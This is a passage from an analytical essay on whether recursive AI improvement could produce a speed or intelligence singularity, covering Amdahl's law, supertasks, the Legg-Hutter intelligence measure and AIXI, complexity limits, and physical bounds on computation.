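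At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, these researchers are only four times as fast as at the start. Later, design takes almost no time and speed doubles every three months. This growth is only exponential, but by year 20 it has raised their speed by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Computer scientists know this effect as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 discussed how much a computer could gain from parallel processors. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

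1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if s is enormous, this can't exceed 1/(1 − p). In the example, design takes 24 of the first generation's 27 months, so p is 8/9 and no generation can ever be more than nine times as fast as the first.

Thorstad argues the same way, without naming Amdahl, that if only nine-tenths of a process can speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. He lists possible bottlenecks, including generating energy, mining materials and building factories, and concludes that a single one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. That conclusion is too strong for a speed explosion if the bottleneck only adds a step that takes a fixed time. Such a step limits how many generations fit into a year, which rules out a strict singularity, but computers can still eventually reach any finite speed.

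The factory delay may not even keep growth down to an exponential. During the tenth generation, the researchers design for two subjective years and then wait 128 subjective years for the factory. They could use that time to plan a much larger improvement for the next generation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* includes a model in which every improvement affects research only after a fixed delay. Capability stays finite on every date, however short the delay, but the *number* of doublings eventually grows exponentially. With a three-month delay and the paper's illustrative feedback strength of r = 1.386, the number of completed doublings would grow about 3.7-fold every year in the long run, whereas in the table it rises by only four a year.

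For this to happen, the researchers would have to design computers far more advanced than any they had tested. Simulation might help, and it would speed up along with the computers. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one reader pointed out that engineers already have to simulate chips before making them. Yudkowsky replied that even computers from 1998 could probably check a modern chip's design, but that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. To simulate a new material, someone also has to measure its properties. The more often the researchers need such measurements, the closer their progress will be to the steady doublings in the table.

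In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives a wide range for how long a generation can take in AI research. Improving the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, improving how a model is trained can take months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, can take decades. A speed explosion depends on hardware, which is at the slow end of this range. Ord thinks AI might shorten all these times substantially but expects each to have some minimum.

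### Can everything else speed up too?

Yudkowsky's scenario avoids such delays because its robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. If they turn out to be the bottleneck, he would replace the research curve R(y) with another curve, R_sm(y), which gives their speed after y years of work by their own clock. The equation becomes

dy/dt = R_sm(y),

and the integral test applies as before. For example, if robots double in speed with every ten years of their own work, the doublings take 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, and add up to 20 years. Slow progress in robotics would postpone the explosion but not prevent it.

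The building step doesn't need to improve as fast as the chips. Suppose building takes three months for the first generation and gets 20% shorter each time. All the building then takes 15 months, and infinitely many generations fit into five and a quarter years. But if the building time were three months divided by the generation number, the total would again grow without limit.

If physics set no limits, no step in making a computer would have a minimum duration, so Yudkowsky's reply would work in principle. But a faster mind doesn't by itself make a furnace heat up faster or a ship arrive sooner. People or machines would have to keep shortening every such step, and a single necessary step that they couldn't keep shortening would prevent infinite speed.

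Work that only humans can do causes a similar problem. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the long-run growth of research capacity depends on the slower of two processes: the growth of effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that still need a human. As that share falls, those tasks limit research less. If a person had to spend an afternoon approving every new chip design, that afternoon would have the same effect as the three months in the table, although growth would be much faster before the effect became noticeable.

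### When progress stalls

Even if every step can speed up, the researchers may run out of ideas for a while. Yudkowsky's imaginary ten-year gap in chip progress shrank to about eight weeks because it came after six doublings. The same gap would last ten years at the start and five minutes after twenty doublings. A stall is therefore most serious at the beginning, before the researchers have gained much speed.

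Progress could also stall repeatedly, because each chip technology eventually runs out of room for improvement. Suppose this happens after every ten doublings of speed, and that finding the first replacement takes ten years of work, the second a hundred, the third a thousand, and so on. The calendar delays are then about three and a half days, 50 minutes and 29 seconds, and all later delays add up to a fraction of a second. The delays would stop shrinking only if each replacement took at least 1,024 times as much work as the last, which is equivalent to effort growing by a factor of 2 with each doubling of speed.

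This assumes the researchers can end a stall by working faster. If they need data from an experiment that takes ten calendar years, the stall lasts ten years, however fast they think.

However, Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments on his essay that a process that feeds on its own output can get stuck "for a billion years" if that output stops growing. For this reason, he expected that most AIs would not take off. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A compiler can make itself faster by optimizing its own code, but doing so again brings no further gain.

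Even without physical limits, a speed explosion could stall permanently, because researchers might never find out how to make the faster computers that are possible. The argument also needs the premise that there is always another doubling to find and that the work of finding it grows more slowly than the researchers' speed. The history of chips supports this premise for a little over twenty doublings, but a strict singularity requires it to hold for infinitely many.

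### What happens at the end of year four?

Finally, even if every premise is true and speed passes every finite value before the end of year four, it doesn't follow that the computers are infinitely fast at the end of year four.

Philosophers call an infinite series of actions completed in a finite time a *supertask*. The best-known example is a lamp that the British philosopher James Thomson described in 1954. The lamp is off at first. Someone presses its switch to turn it on, presses it again after one minute, again after another half a minute, then a quarter, and so on. Is the lamp on or off after two minutes? Thomson argued that it can't be on, because the person always turned it off again after turning it on. It can't be off either, because the person always turned it back on after turning it off. Thomson concluded that nobody could complete such a series, even in principle.

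In 1962 the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf found the mistake. Thomson's instructions determine whether the lamp is on at every moment before two minutes have passed, but not at the two-minute mark itself. The lamp could be on or off then without contradicting anything that happened earlier. Thomson derived a contradiction only by assuming that one of the presses must produce the final state, although there is no last press.

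The speed explosion has the same structure. Suppose the odd-numbered generations of computers are in Tokyo and the even-numbered ones are in Toronto. By the end of year four, the researchers have left every computer in the series, in both cities, because each had a successor that was ready before then. Although the series contains infinitely many computers, none of them is infinitely fast.

Zeno's puzzle about a runner seems easier to answer than the puzzle of a speed explosion. The runner covers half the course, then half of what remains, and so on. We say that he arrives at the finish because we assume that he moves continuously and can't jump elsewhere at the last instant. Continuity doesn't help in the same way with a speed explosion, because a speed that passes every finite value can't arrive at a finite value. A mathematician can define the speed at the moment of the explosion as infinite.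 *The Singularity Has a Distribution* does this for capability from that moment onward, but leaves the process of improvement undefined after it.

A related idea is the *Zeno machine*, an imaginary computer that takes one second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Such a machine might solve problems that no ordinary computer can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. A Zeno machine could run the program and switch on a light if it stopped. If the light were still off after two seconds, that would mean the program runs forever.

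But this works only if we add a rule that a light that has been off throughout the two seconds is also off at the end of them. The rule is reasonable for a light that never changes, but it doesn't determine the final state of Thomson's lamp, which switches on and off infinitely many times. Similarly, if we assume that records don't vanish, a proof that the researchers wrote down in year three could still exist at the end of year four. But if they changed their minds about a question infinitely many times, nothing in the series would determine their final answer.

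These puzzles don't refute the speed explosion. Benacerraf's reply shows that the lamp gives us no reason to think a strict singularity is contradictory. But the puzzles do undermine any prediction about what would happen at the end of year four. The researchers would never reach that moment by their own clock. People outside would reach it, and they might find the computers gone, stopped, or running at human speed again. Each outcome is consistent with everything that happened before then.

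## Without physical limits, could intelligence rise forever?

Even with computers of any speed, AI researchers would not necessarily become more intelligent without end. Some tasks have a best possible performance, and a machine that has reached it can only get faster at that task. Whether intelligence in general has such a ceiling depends partly on what "intelligence" means.

### Games with a perfect player

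Hutter imagines a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. Just 5,478 positions can arise in the game, so a program can store a best move for each and never lose. No machine could play more intelligently than that, so a speed explosion in this world would only make the players faster.

Chess also has a perfect strategy. A program could follow every line of play to the end of the game, then work backward, choosing the move with the best guaranteed result in each position. The calculation is finite, but far too large for any real computer. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Without physical limits, engineers could build both, but no amount of hardware could improve on perfect play.

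The same is true of any fixed set of tasks with a top score. The ceiling can also be lower than the top score. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner could lose a game whose rules favor the other side, and would still need experiments to learn about the world.

### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

A general measure of intelligence should not depend on one game, or on any finite list of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula covers infinitely many environments:

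Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
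- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π), the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a twenty-bit one. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

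By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have worked would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then calculates the reward it can expect over the whole future from each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI's performance eventually becomes optimal in every environment where this is possible for a general agent.

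AIXI is not all-knowing, however. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each yes earns the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live. AIXI could lose to that player in this game and still have better average performance over all environments.

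Υ can't exceed 1, even though it is a sum of infinitely many terms. No agent can earn more than 1 in any environment, and Legg and Hutter encode the programs so that the weights add up to at most 1.

The ceiling exists whichever reference computer one chooses, but the choice may affect which agent reaches it, so "the most intelligent possible agent" is partly a matter of convention. A description that is short in one programming language can be longer in another, which changes the weights. Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AIXI is guaranteed the top score when it uses the same reference computer as the measure.

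### Can intelligence explode under a ceiling?

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from an intelligence *singularity*, in which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If the measure of intelligence has a maximum, a singularity is impossible, but an explosion could still occur unless humans are already too close to that maximum.

On any bounded measure of intelligence, the proportionality thesis must eventually fail, but it may hold for long enough to produce superintelligence. That depends on how far humans are below the maximum. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, as in Chalmers's example. If humans score half the maximum, only seven generations of machines are possible. If they score a thousandth of it, 72 are possible, and 49 are enough for a hundredfold gain.

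Hutter thinks humans are probably far from the top of the scale of intelligence, but he can't rule out that we are near it. People have sometimes dismissed behavior as irrational, then found it sensible once they understood its goal, so we may be better at achieving our goals than we look. If we are near the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than we are, but not incomprehensibly so.

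A change of scale can turn a bounded rise into an infinite one. In Hutter's example, the perfect chess program has intelligence 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t, so the programs become perfect at t = 1 and nothing dramatic happens. If we instead measure the programs' intelligence by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the new score goes to infinity at t = 1. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion, because the last steps are tiny on the original scale.

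Ord compares such cases to what physicists call a *coordinate singularity*. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return. Decades later, physicists showed that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that better coordinates remove it, though none remove the infinity at the center.

However, small gains on a bounded scale can matter a lot. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage in Υ might decide which agents survive, much as a split second decides a race. Υ can also level off while progress continues forever. If each generation of machines masters environments one bit more complex than the last generation could, the complexity they can handle rises without limit. But the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so the gains in Υ must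 shrink toward zero. Whether intelligence has leveled off depends on which of the two numbers we take to be intelligence, which is the problem of scale again.

The bound on Υ is therefore weak evidence that machines would reach a point where they could no longer improve. It follows from Legg and Hutter's decision to cap the rewards and shrink the weights, and any average of capped scores has a maximum. Hutter thinks the true scale of intelligence may be unbounded in a world as rich as the real one.

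### A ceiling that no program can reach

A fast enough computer could reach the ceiling in chess by playing perfectly, but no computer could run AIXI, which sets the ceiling on the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can always work out AIXI's next action in a finite number of steps.

Computing K means finding the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to try all the shorter ones and see what they produce, but some of them run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Researchers with ever faster computers could keep finding shorter descriptions, but they could not always be sure they had found the shortest, because greater speed does not provide such a method. A Zeno machine could get around this by completing infinitely many steps in a finite time, but a computer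 whose speed is finite on every date cannot do that.

Hutter concludes that real machines can get closer and closer to AIXI's score but never reach it. If so, there is always a better program to write, and improvement could go on forever, as an endless intelligence explosion seems to need. But the gains could soon become imperceptible, because all of them together come to less than the initial distance to AIXI's score, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains.

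Because Υ is uncomputable, machines choosing a successor could not calculate it for a new design, so they would have to test the design. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and develops an approximation. But any practical test uses a finite sample of environments, and if its scores are capped, it has a maximum, as noughts and crosses does. Machines that kept improving would therefore have to keep inventing harder tests.

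One could instead choose a measure that avoids the problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly, rather than to those with the shortest descriptions. That might make intelligence easier to measure, but the score would still have a ceiling because it would be a weighted average of capped rewards.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that does what no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. The abilities of mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within what ordinary computers could do, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of that range. Chalmers added that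 if nature contains uncomputable processes, an AI with access to the physical world might build a device that uses them.

Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. One particular ideal is unreachable because it is uncomputable, but we can't infer from this how far below it people are.

### What faster hardware buys on hard problems

Many problems are computable but take an extremely long time to solve. If a method takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, doubling a computer's speed lets it solve problems only one unit larger in the same time. If the method takes n³ steps, the same doubling raises the size by 26%. The table starts with a computer that can just solve a problem of size 50 in the time available.

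| Computer's speed | Largest size if the cost is 2^n | Largest size if the cost is n³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 60 | 504 |
| about 1 million | 70 | 5,080 |
| about 1 billion | 80 | 51,200 |

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, counted such computational demands among the reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. This objection is serious in a world with physical limits, but without them it no longer counts against a combined explosion. Researchers in the four-year series have endless subjective time before the end of year four, so they could finish any finite calculation, however much work it required. An intelligence explosion without a speed explosion would not give them this extra time. If each new generation took twice as much work as the last, and the designers' gains in intelligence did not help them work faster, the 49th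 generation would take about 560 trillion years.

It is also hard to know which problems really require a lot of computation. A well-known example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. For a quarter of a century, computer scientists widely assumed that even the best method would need exponential time, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its internal models, which had found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the company also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic published a separate disproof within hours. According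 to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), both methods are purely theoretical and don't make real programs faster.

Other limits have held up. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* covers a proof that an internal Claude model found and Anthropic published in November 2026, with a version checked in Lean. The proof concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, the full formula has more than six billion terms. The proof shows that no scheme of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size, so no mathematician, however intelligent, could find such a shortcut.

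The most famous question of this kind, still open, is whether P equals NP, meaning whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most researchers suspect that the answer is no, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Even if the answer is yes, the methods for solving these problems could still be too slow to use in practice, as Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out.

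McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument in a 2012 note, *There Are No "Extendible Methods" in David Chalmers's Sense Unless P=NP*. He took an extendible method to be one that yields a series of programs, each able to solve larger problems than the last. The problems come from an NP-complete class, so a fast solution to that class would give a fast solution to everything in NP. If each program had to solve every problem up to its size quickly, the method would show that P equals NP. Since that is probably false, McDermott concluded that there are no extendible methods.

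Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered him in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP, but argued that an intelligence explosion doesn't need programs with such a guarantee, only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. This answer is convincing, because people can't solve every large NP-complete problem quickly either. A machine could be far better than any human at science and engineering and still fail on the same worst cases.

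The objection also doesn't apply to Chalmers's argument, which depends only on the small extension from AI to AI+. He and McDermott disagreed less about the upper limit of intelligence. McDermott accepted that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilization were also the highest level possible. Chalmers thought it would be just as surprising if the two levels were close together.

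### Chalmers's structural obstacles

Even if every system did its best to improve on itself, the loop could fail because of what Chalmers calls *structural obstacles*. He lists limits in intelligence space (his name for the range of possible minds), failure of takeoff and diminishing returns, and considers local maxima separately.

A limit in intelligence space would block the argument only if humans were at or near it. Chalmers finds this unlikely, since evolution would have to have happened to reach the limit only recently. This is a reasonable argument against a limit just above human intelligence, but it gives no estimate of how much higher intelligence could rise.

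Takeoff fails if more intelligent minds are possible but we can't build one. Chalmers points to our ability to write programs and simulate physical systems as signs that we can. According to the literature review, Walsh objects that people who expect a singularity often treat roughly human intelligence as the critical threshold, which may only reflect a human point of view. The threshold could be higher. Ord adds that an explosion might start and then stall early because of some weakness in the first AI. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels of intelligence.

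Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, and his main reply is the proportionality thesis.

A *local maximum* is a design that every small change makes worse, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers's reply relies on the many ways in which minds can vary. If a hundred independent kinds of change each had an even chance of making a mind worse, the chance that all of them would is about one in 10^30. But after many rounds of improvement, a system's designers have already used the changes that helped, so the remaining changes are more likely to make it worse than changes to a randomly chosen design would be.

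Chalmers calls a jump to a distant, better design "hill-leaping", but concedes that some regions of intelligence space may be unreachable by either small steps or leaps. Ord suggests, more concretely, that even the best possible neural network might be far below the best intelligence that the same computing power could support. To improve further, researchers would have to find a different kind of program.

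With unlimited speed, they could find one by running every program up to a given length for a fixed number of steps, scoring each on a test, and keeping the best. They would not get stuck at a local maximum, because the search would not depend on making successive small improvements. But they would need a test that a computer can score by itself. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that performance may level off on tasks without them, even with unlimited computing power. If scoring required an experiment in the outside world, the search would have to wait for the result.

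Brute force would not support the proportionality thesis either, which says that a more intelligent designer can create proportionately more intelligent systems. Two designers who run an exhaustive search with the same test will find the same program, even if one is far more intelligent. Intelligence matters when computing is too scarce to try everything and the designer has to guess where to look, or when someone has to invent a better test. Chalmers's argument depends on how much intelligence helps in those cases, and removing the physical limits doesn't answer that.

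## Which physical limits would stop the explosions, and how soon?

If known physics is right, neither speed nor the number of generations can become infinite. Signals need time to cross a computer, erasing information gives off heat, and a fast operation requires more energy than a slow one. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* connects these constraints with three constants: the speed of light c, Boltzmann's constant k and Planck's constant h. Some of the limits are a few hundred times above today's computers and others more than 10^34 times above them, so how soon an explosion would stop depends heavily on which limit applies.

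### The speed of light

A signal takes at least d/c to cross a machine of width d, where c is the speed of light. For a width of ten centimeters, that is about a third of a billionth of a second. If every step of a calculation needs a result from the far side, the machine can take at most about three billion steps per second.

Chips are already close to the limit set by the speed of light. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimeters during one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Adding processors doesn't help, because the limit is on serial speed. Engineers have to make the machine smaller or arrange the work so that signals rarely need to cross it.

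Brains are much further from the limit. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 meters per second, and light is three million times faster. If the time signals take to cross the brain sets the pace of thought, a machine with the size and layout of a brain could think up to three million times as fast as we do. The margin may be larger, because many nerve fibers are slower than that. A machine a tenth as wide could be another ten times faster.

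### Landauer's limit and heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 doesn't reveal which of three possible inputs produced it. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, which is some 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum, but pumping the heat out to warmer surroundings costs at least as much as the cooling saves.

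Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. Applying it again restores the original bits, so no information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation.

However, real computers make errors, and a reversible machine has to erase the bits that record them. Reilly and Lloyd show that even at a tiny error rate, the energy this takes grows at least in proportion to the length of the computation. Reversible circuits also save energy by moving electric charge gradually, so they save most when they run slowly. They could greatly increase throughput for a given power supply, but they are less useful for increasing serial speed.

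### How much room is left in present chips?

Engineers will probably struggle to make processors more efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's processors, could become without reversible logic. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably. A simple multiplication switches at least 30 transistors, and possibly thousands, and each switch also has to charge a wire. Their central estimate is that CMOS can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, which is fewer than eight doublings.

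Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% per year. At that pace, the 207-fold gain would run out around 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release in 2022. One standard deviation in the estimate moves this date about five years either way. A loop in which AI designed the chips could use up the gain much sooner.

A different technology might go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about ten erased bits per arithmetic operation. Landauer's limit then allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the note's figure for current chips. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the energy used in the wires and the extra energy needed for reliability.

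Once efficiency stops improving, more computing requires more power. The power capacity of the largest data center has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If a one-gigawatt center kept up that pace for twelve years, it would use about 20 terawatts, as much as all of humanity uses today. The trend therefore has to slow within about a decade, regardless of progress in chips. Forethought estimates that AI could eventually use 300,000 times as much power on Earth as it did in early 2025, and that capturing all the Sun's light would allow a further billionfold increase. But extra power mostly allows more chips to run, which increases throughput but not serial speed.

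### How fast could a kilogram compute?

Energy also limits the rate of computing, even if no heat escapes. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state:

Δt ≥ h/4E,

where E is its average energy above the lowest possible level. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd concluded that a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. The energy in one kilogram of matter is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so an ideal one-kilogram computer could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

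Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. It is usually written as mc²/h, which gives 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's reasoning, partly for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

Lloyd's limit caps the total number of operations per second that a computer can perform with a given amount of energy. Dividing that energy evenly among a thousand logic gates makes each one a thousand times slower than a single gate using all of it, so the total stays the same.

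Nobody knows how to build such a machine. It would have to convert all its mass into usable energy, and its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

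The bound may be less fundamental than it looks. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that exceeds it. Normally each operation puts the machine into a new, clearly different state. Jordan's design spreads the machine's state over many steps of the calculation at once, so it passes through only about three clearly different states however many operations it performs. This removes the upper limit on operations per second for a given amount of energy.

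But one version of Jordan's design needs another quantum bit for each operation, so a longer calculation requires a larger machine. Jordan argues that a true speed limit must account for how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts this. Lloyd's figure is therefore a good estimate for conventional designs, but energy alone does not prove that it holds for every possible computer.

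### Memory, and what it costs to be serial

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. For a kilogram in a ball ten centimeters across, this is about 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram confined to a liter could really store about 2 × 10^31. By comparison, a brain that stored ten bits at each of its roughly 10^14 synapses would hold 10^15.

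A fast serial computer has to be small, which limits its memory. In Lloyd's one-liter machine, a bit could flip ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so most of the work has to be parallel. Compressing the machine shortens the crossing but reduces the memory. At the extreme, the machine's one kilogram of matter becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 meters. It then holds only 4 × 10^16 bits, but a signal crosses it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it can work serially. Lloyd leaves open whether anyone could use a black hole as a computer, even in principle.

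*Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle* gives a formula for this trade-off. For a simple serial computer with I bits of memory that takes ν steps per second, Iν² can't exceed about 10^86. A mind that needed 10^16 bits could therefore take at most 10^35 steps per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit for a one-kilogram quantum computer working serially at 10^42 operations per second, regardless of its memory. Both figures are far below Lloyd's throughput limit of 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

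### The whole universe's budget

The total amount of computing also seems to be finite. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for anyone here to reach them. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Such a civilization could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

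An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and keeping a computer colder than this would take a constant supply of energy. Dividing the civilization's energy by kT ln 2 at this temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits that it could ever process. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years, which is enough time for 400 doublings at 18 months each. Starting from a single bit, 400 doublings would roughly reach this limit.

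In a speed explosion, each generation of computers runs twice as fast for half as long, so every generation performs the same number of operations. If the first generation works for two years at 10^16 operations per second, each generation performs 6 × 10^23 operations, and the budget would allow about 10^96 generations. Other limits would stop the four-year series first, but the budget still rules out infinitely many generations. It also rules them out for an intelligence explosion, however slowly the generations arrive, because designing each one takes at least some computing.

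This result depends on the energy that drives the expansion staying constant. If that energy faded, the horizon might disappear, and the limit on computation with it. If it grew stronger, the limit would be much lower. The calculation also assumes that each bit takes Landauer's minimum energy to process, so a reversible computer might be able to do more.

### Where the four-year series fails

Suppose the series starts with a computer that performs 10^16 operations per second, about as many as ten H100s. The table shows how far the series could go before reaching each limit. The two rows for chip efficiency assume that the power supply doesn't grow.

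| Limit | What it caps | Possible speed-up | Doublings | Time left before the end of year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS efficiency | Throughput | 207 | 7.7 | 7 days |
| Landauer's limit, without reversible logic | Throughput | 3 million | 21.5 | 42 seconds |
| Light crossing a brain-sized machine | Serial speed | 3 million | 21.5 | 42 seconds |
| Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter | Throughput | 10^24 | 80 | 10^-16 seconds |
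| Lloyd's ideal kilogram | Throughput | 5 × 10^34 | 115 | 2 × 10^-27 seconds |

The series would fail before it reached even the strictest of these limits, a week before the end (last column), because each new computer has to exist before the researchers can move to it. After ten doublings, they have 17 hours to design the next generation, build it and transfer themselves. After 16 doublings they have 16 minutes, less than the bacterium *E. coli* needs to divide. After 58 they have a fifth of a nanosecond. Even if they could design and assemble a ten-centimeter computer instantly, a signal traveling at the speed of light could not cross it before the next one was due. The 115 doublings to Lloyd's limit are out of reach on this schedule unless the computers become far smaller.

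With current construction methods, the series would fail almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years. If each generation needed a new data center, the second doubling would already overrun the year it is supposed to take. Faster construction would delay the failure, but any fixed minimum construction time would still rule out runaway acceleration.

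### What the limits mean for intelligence

These limits cap operations, memory and signals, but they restrict intelligence only indirectly, because a better algorithm can do more with the same number of operations. An intelligence explosion could therefore continue on hardware that had stopped improving.

An intelligence explosion could not continue forever on a computer with finite memory. Such a computer can hold only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best by any given measure. Nobody knows how much better that program is than today's programs.

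Forethought guesses that better software could be worth about a 10^12-fold increase in computing. It estimates that a human brain performs 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29. That is a gap of 10^5, if their operations are equally useful. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10 because brains learn from poor data and evolved under biological constraints. Every step is uncertain. If training the model took only 10^27 operations, for example, the total would be 100 times smaller.

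Chalmers's hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 steps of 10%. A 10^12-fold improvement in software would be enough if each step needed no more than 1.76 times as much computing as the one before. Adding Forethought's highest estimates for chips and solar power brings the total to 10^32, which would allow each step to need up to 4.5 times as much as the last. If the computing needed grew faster than that, the explosion would stop before the 49th step.

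Physical limits also bring back an objection that unlimited speed had removed, that ability may grow only with the logarithm of computing. If so, 80 doublings produce only 80 small gains. Gains are also small on problems where the number of steps grows exponentially with size. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer that can solve problems up to size 50 could reach only size 130 after a speed-up of 10^24, or about 80 doublings. If the problem takes n³ steps, the same speed-up would take the computer from size 50 to size five billion. Whether physical limits allow superintelligence therefore depends on which kind of problem matters more.

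### Could physics allow infinite computation?

Some physicists have looked for a way around these limits in general relativity, where clocks on different paths through space and time can measure different durations. In a *Malament-Hogarth spacetime*, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer receives the result after a finite time by another clock. Like a Zeno machine, this arrangement would reveal whether any given program ever stops, but the computer doesn't need to be fast.

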